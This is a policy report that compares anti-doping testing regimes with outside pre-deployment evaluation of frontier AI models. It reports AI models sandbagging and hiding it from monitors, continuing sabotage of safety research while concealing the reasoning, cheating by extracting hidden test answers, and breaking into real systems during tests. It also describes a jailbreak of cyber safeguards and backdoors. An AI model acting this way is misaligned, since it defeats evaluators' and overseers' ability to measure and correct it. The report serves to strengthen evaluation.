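# Evaluator access rights for frontier AI: what anti-doping suggests about unannounced tests, long-term profiles and stored samples

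## Background: doping tests, model tests and the problem they share

Evaluator access rights, set by contract or by law, let an outside body (an evaluator) test an AI model or examine its developer's practices without asking permission each time. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The companies that train these models (frontier developers) often let evaluators test a model before release, but keep much of the control over how the testing is done. Evaluators may be private organisations or parts of a government, and most work by invitation.

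Sport used to test for drugs on similar terms, at competitions whose dates every athlete knew, and athletes learned to be clean on those dates. Sports bodies responded with unannounced tests, records of each athlete's blood and steroid values over years, and stored samples that laboratories can retest when their methods improve. No published study appears to compare that system with AI model testing in detail, so any lesson from one for the other is an inference from two separate literatures.

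### How a doping test works

A doping test starts when an official tells the athlete in person that a test is due. Someone then accompanies the athlete until the procedure ends, according to *Doping Control at a Glance* (2015), a leaflet from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). The athlete picks a collection vessel and provides urine while an officer watches. If the test requires blood, a health professional draws it. The sample goes into two bottles, A and B, which are sealed in the athlete's presence. The athlete and officer then fill in a form together, with room for complaints about the process, according to *Figuring out the Doping Control Process* (2024), a guide from the university sports federation FISU.

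Both bottles go to a WADA-accredited laboratory, one of about 30 in the world according to the German broadcaster DW. The laboratory analyses the A sample and keeps the B sample sealed. If it detects a prohibited substance, or signs of a prohibited method such as a blood transfusion, it reports an adverse analytical finding. Under WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2021), the rulebook for the whole system, that finding proves a violation once the B sample confirms it or the athlete waives the second analysis. Under the Code, the responsible bodies may also store negative samples and re-analyse them later, usually with a better method. The laboratory sends its results to both the body in charge of the test and WADA, so the athlete cannot withhold a bad one.

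The Code classes a test as in-competition if it takes place between 11:59 p.m. on the day before a competition and the end of that competition, including the sample collection that follows. All other tests are out-of-competition. These are usually no-advance-notice tests, meaning the athlete gets no warning before the official arrives. Athletes in the highest-priority group must file their whereabouts so that officials can find them. Some common medicines are banned only in-competition, while steroids and the blood-boosting hormone EPO are banned at all times.

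The Code and *2022 Anti-Doping Landscape* (2022), a short guide from the International Testing Agency (ITA), divide the work among several organisations as follows.

| Body | Part in doping control |
|---|---|
| World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) | Writes the Code and the yearly Prohibited List, accredits laboratories, checks that other bodies comply |
| International federations, such as those for swimming or athletics | Order tests on athletes under their rules, anywhere; bring cases at international level |
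| National anti-doping agencies | Order tests on their country's athletes and on any athlete present in the country |
| Major event organisers, such as the International Olympic Committee | Order tests at their events, and beforehand on athletes entered for them |
| International Testing Agency (ITA) | Runs testing programmes for federations and event organisers that hand them over |
| Accredited laboratories | Analyse samples |
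| Court of Arbitration for Sport | Hears appeals |

WADA "is not a Testing agency", according to a comment in the Code. It orders tests only in exceptional circumstances, when someone has raised a problem with the responsible body and that body has not dealt with it. The ITA gets its authority from other bodies. For the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, the International Olympic Committee delegated the planning and delivery of the anti-doping programme to it.

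Two features of the arrangement are directly relevant to AI. First, athletes accept the rules as a condition of taking part in sport, and the Code then gives any body with authority over an athlete a full access right, allowing it to demand a sample "at any time and at any place". Second, the authorities overlap. A swimmer training abroad can be tested by her federation, her own national agency and the host country's agency, so she can still be tested if her agency at home is lax. The main exception is during an event, when a single organisation controls testing at the venues and other bodies must ask before they test there.

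The *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Sport Integrity Australia, protects the overlap further by forbidding one body from unduly impeding another's authorised tests. Sport Resolutions' *WADA shares final drafts of the 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* traces the new rule to two reports that stressed the value of testing by someone other than the athlete's own national agency.

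### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Evaluators mainly check whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, whether it would help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it could escape or undermine human oversight when acting on its own (loss of control).

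The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is the fullest public account by a government evaluator of its own work, and covers roughly the British institute's first year. Staff began with automated question sets, and another model graded the answers against experts' marking schemes. They also gave the model tools and set it multi-step tasks, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system. Specialists then probed the model by hand. The most expensive tests measured how much the model helped people, by comparing those who used it with those who had only existing tools such as internet search. Light automated testing took one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, and the deepest tier could take several weeks.

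Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a task at first may pass with a better prompt, a software tool or further training on similar problems. The institute therefore asked developers for a "helpful only" version as well as the finished product. This version lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The institute also wanted to be able to switch safeguards on and off and train the model further. Black-box access gives evaluators only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also covers its weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activity. An embedded assessment goes further and gives evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents.

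Even with good access, the institute thought the science of evaluation was too immature to certify a system as safe. AI evaluators work with less settled methods than doping laboratories, which follow a fixed standard and a published list of banned substances. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the leading developers' own account of outside testing, concedes that the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

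Four evaluators come up most often. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research focuses on deception, including models that hide what they are trying to do. The other two are government bodies. One of them, the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of Britain's science department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to compel access to models and depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 Anthropic for the first time released a model without submitting it to the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

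The American counterpart, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), is part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same body under a new name. The White House finalised federal tests of models' hacking abilities in August 2026, and these are voluntary too (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026).

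### When the tested party sets the terms

Testing on competition day suited stimulants, the drugs that sports officials first worried about, because they act at once and athletes had to take them that day. Anabolic steroids work slowly, through months of harder training. Catlin, Fitch and Ljungqvist (2008), in *Medicine and science in the fight against doping in sport*, describe how users built muscle during training and stopped taking the drugs before competitions where they would be tested. Even a competent laboratory could therefore fail to detect steroid use.

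An example with invented numbers shows how much a test loses in this way. Suppose that one athlete in ten dopes, a surprise test catches half of the dopers, and no clean athlete ever fails. A pass then lowers the chance that an athlete is doping from 10% to about 5%. If athletes can pick the day and the test catches only one doper in fifty, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.8%. A failed test is still as strong evidence of doping as before, but a pass, which athletes and federations like to cite, is now almost no evidence that an athlete is clean.

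Similarly, a model that builds a working cyberattack under conditions the developer chose can build cyberattacks, but a failure may reflect those conditions rather than a lack of ability. The evaluator may have had only three days at the end of a release schedule, or an earlier version that the developer then trained further. The safeguards may also have been switched on, in which case the test measured how readily the model refuses rather than what it can do.

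Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the "timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that draw on non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar account from the developers' side, but adds a reason: they bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is sensible, since testing a half-trained model can waste everybody's time. But the company that judges when a test will be meaningful also has a product to launch, and outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the date to suit the test or the launch.

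### Where athletes and models differ

Unlike an athlete, a model can be copied and frozen. Drug traces leave the body within days or months, so the timing of a doping test matters a lot. A checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training, does not change. An evaluator with the right to use one could run many copies side by side, or return in two years with a better test. The evaluator could also test at night without disturbing anyone, whereas the Code expects testers to have serious and specific suspicion before they call on an athlete between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., unless the athlete has agreed to those hours. Repeated runs of one model still vary somewhat, but evaluators can account for that statistically.

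Copying also makes it much easier to cheat by substitution than it is in sport. A doping control officer watches the athlete produce the urine sample, but an evaluator has no comparable assurance that the model behind the interface is the one customers will later use. A developer could supply a slightly different copy, deliberately or by mistake. The weights are also only part of a released product. Web search, new software tools or further training can change what a model can do, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A frozen checkpoint is therefore weaker evidence about the service built on it than about the checkpoint itself.

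**Offences.** Doping is a listed offence, while an AI model's dangerous ability is not in itself wrongdoing. The Code defines doping as any of eleven rule violations. WADA can put a substance on the Prohibited List if it meets two of three criteria (it can enhance performance, it can harm health, it offends the spirit of sport), and athletes cannot challenge the choice. Liability is strict, so for most substances any reported quantity is a violation, whether or not the athlete meant to take it. Sport has also banned things it could not detect. The Olympic list at first named only drugs that laboratories could find. According to Catlin and colleagues, officials dropped that limit after cyclists received blood transfusions just before the 1984 Games, when the practice was considered unethical but was not forbidden.

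With AI the order is closer to the reverse, because evaluators can measure abilities that no rule prohibits. A model that finds security flaws is as useful to an engineer who repairs them as to a thief. When a model crosses a danger threshold in a developer's safety framework, the developer usually has to add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, so a "positive" result leads to a decision about release rather than a finding of wrongdoing. This limits what AI governance could borrow from the Code's penalties. It would be easier to borrow the violations that concern the test itself, such as refusing to give a sample, tampering with it, or missing three tests or whereabouts filings within twelve months. For example, a rule against giving evaluators the wrong model would not require agreement on how much biological knowledge is too much.

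**Incentives.** An athlete who dopes wants only to look clean when tested. A frontier developer may want the same model to score high on commercial benchmarks and low on danger tests, often for the same skill. Sport measures speed and drug use separately, with a stopwatch and a laboratory, but writing good software and breaking into software require many of the same skills. If a model leads the coding benchmarks but does poorly on elementary hacking tasks, an evaluator therefore has a reason to look again. The mismatch is not proof of anything, because the AI Security Institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another.

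Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer could train a model to do it, and the institute raised an early concern that someone might one day manipulate systems to fail particular tasks. A model might also sandbag unprompted if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. Athletes always know they are being tested, but this does not change what is already in their urine, whereas a model that recognises an evaluation can change the behaviour being recorded. An evaluator who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model is weak, the elicitation was poor or the model was sandbagging. Training the model further and seeing the developer's internal results would help to separate these explanations, but the evaluator currently has to ask the developer for both.

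## What developers decide about outside testing today

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after at least five outside organisations had tested it. OpenAI's system card (the safety report a developer publishes at launch) and the testers' own accounts describe much of that testing. The testing involved decisions that come up in most releases, any of which can weaken a result even if nobody falsifies anything: whether to have the model tested, by whom, on which checkpoint, when and for how long, how deep the access goes, how heavily the testers may use the model, and what else they learn about it.

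### Whether to test, and who tests

A developer can release a model without any outside testing, which leaves the public with only the developer's own tests at launch. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight companies' flagship models in 2025 and found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

A developer that wants outside scrutiny also chooses what kind. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's own account of its practice, describes three kinds. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to a risk such as cyberattacks. In a methodology review, outsiders check how OpenAI ran its own tests. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and rate how much it would help a novice or an expert.

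OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, whose weights are public. It trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them, asked outsiders to review the methods and results, and changed its process after their comments. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the large labs could run such experiments themselves. Reviewers like these can catch a flaw in the design, but because they run no experiments of their own, they are less likely to notice an ability that OpenAI's experiments failed to bring out.

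The choice of evaluator matters because evaluators have different tests. For GPT-5.5, the security company Irregular covered hacking, SecureBio covered biology and Apollo Research covered deception, while CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested for the American and British governments. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September 2026 but gave comparable American organisations access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. METR also tested Claude Fable 5.1, a more restricted product with the same underlying model, and Anthropic cited METR's findings on the risk of automated AI research. Outside evaluators therefore tested the model, but it missed the institute's cyber tests.

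*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 test runs some weeks earlier, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. Anthropic has not explained why it withheld its next model, and no public evidence links that decision to the test results. Still, a developer that can drop any evaluator can drop the one that found the most problems last time, and the public then cannot compare the old and new models on the same tests.

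An evaluator who gets no access before launch can test the public version afterwards, but this is a poor substitute. Several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 this way, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's filters refused some of their test prompts and sent others to a weaker model, and some evaluators held back their private questions because Anthropic would keep all prompts for 30 days. Models with public weights are easier to test without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, of which METR produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

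### The checkpoint and the calendar

OpenAI gave evaluators different versions of GPT-5.5. CAISI and the AI Security Institute received what OpenAI called a representative launch checkpoint. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received two pre-release checkpoints and ran its question sets on the later one. In February 2025, METR had access only to a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 that was earlier than the released version, so it could have missed abilities the model gained in later training.

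Developers also change safeguards late. Experts at the AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of prompting that got past the cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final set-up worked. OpenAI reports that the final set-up blocked the serious jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. This is useful evidence, but it concerns different attacks from the one the institute found.

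The start date largely determines which checkpoint an evaluator gets. Evaluators who start four weeks before launch have more time but an unfinished model, while those who start in the last week have the finished model but little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles the access periods that developers and evaluators have published. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the entries need checking. SecureBio's report confirms the dates for GPT-5.5, METR's report confirms the week for GPT-4.5, and the Future of Life Institute gives the same start date for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures below for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the two Claude Opus models come only from the compilation. Those for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 come from the Future of Life Institute and show the longest continuous access that any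 outside evaluator had.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Not named | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| Grok-4, 2025 | Not named | More than 5 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Longest of several | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
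| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The longest periods are the hardest to check. xAI reported the five weeks for Grok-4 in a survey but did not name the evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them how they used the time.

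In July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The published figures only partly support this. The British institute's time fell from eight days to three working days between two successive Opus models, but CAISI had one week for both, and METR had only a week with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Short windows are therefore not new, and the testing time for GPT-5 looks more like an exception than a standard that developers later abandoned.

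An evaluator that already has its tests can do a lot in a week. SecureBio had eight days, only six of them weekdays. In that time it ran several question sets and two sets of practical computer tasks, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours questioning the models. Evaluators that need to develop new tests may not have enough time. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch, according to miclchen, and gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

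### Depth, usage limits and background information

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models and information that it intends to make public. It gives deeper access when it agrees that an evaluation needs it. For GPT-5, this included versions with fewer safeguards, selected internal results and, for several organisations, the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

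SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 shows how refusals can limit an evaluation even after a developer removes some safeguards. OpenAI switched off the biological content filter around the model, but the model still refused many requests. In one test that asked it to use biological design tools, it refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the remaining answers. CAISI and the AI Security Institute, by contrast, received an extra checkpoint with reduced refusals for cyber tasks, so they could distinguish refusal from inability.

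Access to the chain of thought also lets evaluators see reasoning that a model does not disclose to the user. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months after GPT-5.5, it placed the model in situations where sabotage of AI safety research had already begun. According to OpenAI's system card, the model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage in its chain of thought but did not disclose it to the user. Without the chain of thought, the institute would have had to recognise the sabotage from the model's actions. The institute did not have full chains of thought for the older models, so its comparisons with them are less reliable.

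**Usage limits.** Axios reported that researchers often share a single access point with other testers and soon hit its usage caps. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its testers had usage limits, though higher ones than customers had. Such limits can cause evaluators to miss a capability that a model shows only occasionally. The hardest cyber exercise that GPT-5.5 completed for the AI Security Institute was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an evaluator with capacity for only three attempts would have a 73% chance of seeing only failures (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

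Long attempts use a lot of capacity. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt, and performance was still improving near that limit. Ten such attempts could take a billion tokens, which would need about 17 hours at a hypothetical cap of one million tokens a minute. If four testers shared that cap equally, each would need nearly three days to run ten attempts. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, METR allowed 32 million tokens for each attempt at its software tasks and saw only modest gains beyond five million.

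**Background information.** An evaluator may also need facts that testing the model cannot provide. To judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's statements that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR said it had assumed these statements were true without verifying them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that METR had introduced a similar checklist for GPT-5, and that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Relying on such answers is better than guessing, but if the developer's answer is wrong, the evaluator's conclusion would rest on a false assumption.

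With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had to rely more on such information. METR expresses its results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers from the test environment. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

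### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a common vocabulary for these arrangements. It separates three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what information they receive about it, and how long they have. It combines these into Access Levels, each of which adds to the one before.

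| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only, but including earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the power to switch filters off | Basic facts, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, and the probabilities behind each word | How the developer ran its internal tests | At least 20 business days |
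| AL3 | Full view of internal activity, with the power to change it, and training towards goals the evaluator sets | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Suppose that a model can write a working cyberattack but sandbags when it recognises a test. At AL1, an evaluator can rule out ordinary refusals by using the helpful-only version, and may find the model discussing the test in its chain of thought. But a model that keeps such thoughts out of its written reasoning would appear less capable than it is. This is a realistic worry, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sandbag without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors.

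At AL2, the evaluator can train the model on similar problems and see whether the ability appears. The evaluator can also use word probabilities to measure rare behaviour. An evaluator who only samples answers needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a thousand, but one with word probabilities can calculate the probability of a short answer directly. An evaluator with AL2 access may still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, if neither the training nor the prompts resemble that input.

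AL3 lets the evaluator look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity, or alter that activity and watch what changes. Charnock and colleagues cite successes with these methods on models with public weights, but found no outside evaluator that had piloted them on a closed model. Even AL3 mostly gives evaluators access to a model and documents about it. METR wanted to know whether further training would teach OpenAI's models to evade the company's monitoring. It judged that normal pre-deployment testing could not answer this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

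The levels work better as a checklist than as a grade, because an evaluation can rank high on one aspect and low on another. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol included the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought, which covers much of the model access in AL1. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 fell short of AL1 in both model access and time. The 20 business days come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and most of the periods in the earlier table are much shorter. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given more time, although xAI's figure for Grok-4, if accurate, would be an exception.

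They also warn that one aspect cannot fully replace another. Word probabilities save some time by letting an evaluator reach a firm result from fewer samples, but a thousand pages of internal reports are of little use to an evaluator with only three days to read them.

### How far the reasons justify control over timing

Developers have good reasons to limit access, and security became a stronger one in summer 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic models also reached real systems during pre-deployment tests after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations, and OpenAI encrypted its Astra checkpoints and tightened controls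 on who could use them.

These incidents justify strict rules about who handles a model and what it can connect to, and a delay when the evaluator's set-up is unsafe. They are a weaker reason to let the developer choose the week of the test, because an evaluator could pass the security checks months in advance. Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every action and supervised work on site. Once a developer's own staff are using a model under tight controls, an evaluator who meets the same controls adds limited risk. Outsiders are harder to supervise than employees, but that difficulty doesn't depend on the date of the test.

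Concerns about intellectual property have even less to do with when a test happens. An evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, and one who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. These risks are reasons to limit the depth of access or to demand confidentiality. A secret can leak as easily in a week the developer picked as in any other, though a longer test gives more chances for a leak.

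Hosting an outside evaluation takes staff time. Employees have to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the testing, and few people at these companies have done it before. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person to reduce the work. Given these demands, a developer could reasonably ask for some notice or refuse to host six evaluations at once, but it doesn't need a veto over the date to do either.

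Of the four reasons, only the launch schedule is directly about timing. Testing a finished model for four weeks could delay the product by four weeks while competitors release theirs. If testing starts earlier, the model may change before launch. One compromise is to start on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final one. OpenAI has partly done this by giving GPT-5's assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

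Launch dates can also be flexible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company started with a limited preview at the US government's request and planned general release some weeks later. A staged release like this leaves time for more testing before most customers have the model.

Launch may be the wrong deadline for outside testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff.

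Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testing windows are short and access is limited because companies take part voluntarily. He told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". But voluntary testing does not have to follow the launch calendar. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. Those four weeks can hardly have suited all four companies' launch schedules.

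## Unannounced testing in sport

Long before sports bodies acted, scientists knew that tests at competitions could not control steroid use. Robert Dugal, who ran the anti-doping laboratory in Montreal, wrote with a colleague in 1974 that effective control would have to take place during training. Dubin's *Doping Control Policy and Practice in Track and Field before September 1988* (1990), part of a Canadian public inquiry's report, quotes that warning and several later ones. Unannounced tests became normal only in the 1990s, and testers had no reliable way to find athletes until the 2000s.

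### From competition day to any day

Steroid users could stop before a competition, pass the test and still benefit, because the effects of the drug last longer than its traces in the body. In 1975 the chemist Manfred Donike estimated that a urine sample taken on competition day could detect steroids for 3 to 21 days after use, depending on the drug and the laboratory's methods, while the benefits could last for weeks or months. Athletes and their doctors planned around each drug's "clearance time", which was how long before a test the athlete had to stop taking it.

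Norway was the first country known to introduce random out-of-competition tests, in 1977. Rowing's governing body became the first international federation to approve such tests in 1982, although rowers still got short notice, according to McKay's *Anti-Doping*, a history of testing that is mainly about cycling. British athletics began a pilot scheme for out-of-competition testing in 1985, according to *Keeping mum about the drugs* (Duncan, 1998).

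The case of the Canadian sprinter Ben Johnson exposed the weakness of competition testing. Johnson lost his 100 metres gold medal at the 1988 Seoul Olympics after a positive steroid test. The Canadian government then appointed Charles Dubin, an Ontario appeal judge, to investigate, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Dubin Inquiry* describes months of testimony about widespread drug use. Johnson had used banned drugs since 1981. Between 1986 and the Seoul Games he took nineteen drug tests, all at competitions, and passed every one before Seoul.

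Ben Johnson failed his drug test in Seoul because his coach and doctor got the timing wrong. They normally allowed 28 clear days between the last injection and a race. In August 1988, Johnson returned from injury and ran steadily slower in Europe, from 9.98 seconds in his first 100 metres there to 10.26 in his last. With a month to go, they gave him three more injections, the last probably on 28 August, about 26 days before the Olympic final. They tried to flush out the drug with diuretics and electrical treatment, and the doctor supplied a mixture of vinegar and honey to mask it, which Johnson said he never drank. Dubin concluded that the two men had panicked. Johnson would probably have passed again if they had kept to their usual schedule.

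Dubin called relying on such tests the "fallacy of in-competition testing". He asked Richard Pound, a vice-president of the International Olympic Committee (IOC), about an athlete who admits on the medication form to taking steroids but passes the test. Pound replied that under the IOC's rules the athlete would keep the medal.

Canada's athletics association adopted a policy of random out-of-competition tests in June 1982, but it had not carried out any by the time the Seoul Games began six years later. When an official came to a sprinters' training camp in Utah in 1985, the coaches objected that testing belonged only at competitions. The two sides agreed to hold a "mini-competition" at the camp and test the athletes who ran in it. In 1986 the board sent the policy back for consultation, which drew seven responses. An athletes' representative on the committee that took over the work opposed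 testing outside competition, especially if other countries were not doing it.

The eventual plan provided for fifteen out-of-competition tests between April and August 1988, compared with well over 200 competition tests in the year from April. The association did not start on time because it had not yet named its national team, though Dubin pointed out that about ninety government-funded athletes were already available. Even if testing had started on time, it might not have caught Johnson, because fifteen tests spread randomly over ninety athletes would have given each of them at most a one-in-six chance of being tested.

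National federations also had a reason not to search too hard for drug use among their own stars. In August 1987, the world governing body for athletics, then called the International Amateur Athletic Federation (IAAF), announced that it would send its own officials to test athletes all year round. Its vice-president, Arne Ljungqvist, promised "to chase the cheaters right into their training havens". But the Los Angeles Times' *Track and Field Group Will Conduct Year-Round Drug Tests* reports that the officials would work mainly at big national events, which athletes could anticipate. According to McKay, the IAAF did not set up a travelling squad that could test anyone anywhere until 1990.

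### Out of competition, but not unannounced

For years, "out-of-competition" tests were not necessarily unannounced. *Doubt on drug-tests* (Rowbottom, 1995) reports that only 39 (16%) of the 242 out-of-competition tests recorded by Britain's Sports Council in 1994 came with no notice. The tester stayed with the athlete once they had met, so the risk of cheating lay in the time before then, when someone else had passed on the message or the athlete had another commitment to finish first.

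Athletes need very little notice to substitute a urine sample. Michele Verroken, who ran the Sports Council's doping unit, said an athlete could use a catheter to fill the bladder with clean urine in a quarter of an hour. John Whetton, a former European 1,500 metres champion who became a tester, put it at 30 seconds in The Independent's *Advance notice is key to cheating the system*. Notice of up to 48 hours also gives some drugs time to leave the body. Whetton said the body eliminates water-based steroids quickly, while oil-based ones linger in fat. He called out-of-competition tests with any notice "a complete and utter waste of resources". Substitution sometimes goes wrong, as it did in the early 1990s for three East German sprinters whose clean samples turned out to be identical.

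Once testers stopped giving notice, they often found nobody at home. McKay reports that by the late 1990s they were completing fewer than half of their missions, and athletes who were out faced few consequences. Some athletes had to leave an address if they went away for more than five days, but they did not have to report where they were each day. In the early 2000s the US Anti-Doping Agency became the first to combine a proper whereabouts system with a "three strikes" rule, which made repeated missed tests an offence. Cycling followed in 2006.

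Surprise tests away from events are now a large part of anti-doping testing. ITA (2025) reports that the International Testing Agency collected more than 44,400 samples in 2024, 54.6% of them out of competition.

### How a no-notice test works under the 2027 rules

A new edition of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *International Standard for Testing*, the mandatory rules for planning tests and collecting samples, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under these rules, testing starts with a risk assessment, which each international federation or national agency must review every year. The assessment covers which drugs would help in the sport, how large the rewards are, and what past cases and tip-offs suggest. According to a comment in the Standard, a sport with few positive tests is not necessarily clean unless it has had an effective testing programme both in and out of competition.

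The organisation then decides whom to test, and when. It must use a significant share of its tests on athletes it has picked deliberately. Grounds for picking someone include a sudden improvement, a late withdrawal from a competition, an injury, a contract about to end, or frequent last-minute changes of location, but the organisation doesn't need evidence of doping. It chooses the remaining athletes at random, preferably giving those at higher risk a greater chance of selection. Coaches and others with a conflict of interest may not take part in choosing. In sports where doping in training is a serious risk, the tests must cover different parts of the year, including the off-season, and not just the days before an event when athletes have gathered in one place.

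The highest-priority athletes go into a registered testing pool. The organisation must plan at least three out-of-competition tests a year for each of them, with a urine sample every time. A second pool, for lower-risk athletes in individual sports, requires one.

Members of the registered pool file their whereabouts four times a year, by the 15th of the month before each quarter begins. For every day of the coming quarter they must give:

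- the address where they will spend the night;
- the name and address of their main training location, on days when they train;
- one 60-minute slot between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m., and the place where testers can find them for the whole of it.

These athletes also file their competition schedule, a photograph and a phone number, and must update the filing as soon as their plans change. An athlete can have a coach or manager do the paperwork but remains responsible for mistakes. The details must let a stranger find the athlete without help. The Standard gives "running in the Black Forest" as an example of an entry that is too vague.

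Testers may also come outside the daily one-hour slot. The athlete should be available during that hour, and only an absence then can count as a missed test. To keep athletes from treating the slot as the only time they could be tested, organisations are to attempt at least one test outside it for each athlete in the registered pool under the Standard, unless their intelligence suggests otherwise.

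If the officer arrives during the slot and cannot find the athlete, the officer should stay and make reasonable efforts to find them until the hour ends. With five minutes left, the officer phones the athlete. An athlete who is at the address or very close by can still take the test, and the officer records the time between the call and the meeting and any sign of tampering. An athlete who cannot get there in time has missed the test, even if the officer finds them later that day and collects a sample. Outside the slot, an officer may phone only in a few exceptional situations, and must record any resulting test as one with advance notice.

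The officer shows the athlete proof of authority, checks the athlete's identity and asks for a signature. The athlete may first finish training or get medical treatment, with the officer or a chaperone watching throughout, but normally can't shower before giving urine. The sample must be the first urine the athlete passes after notification, which leaves little opportunity for the catheter trick. An athlete who refuses at this stage commits a separate violation.

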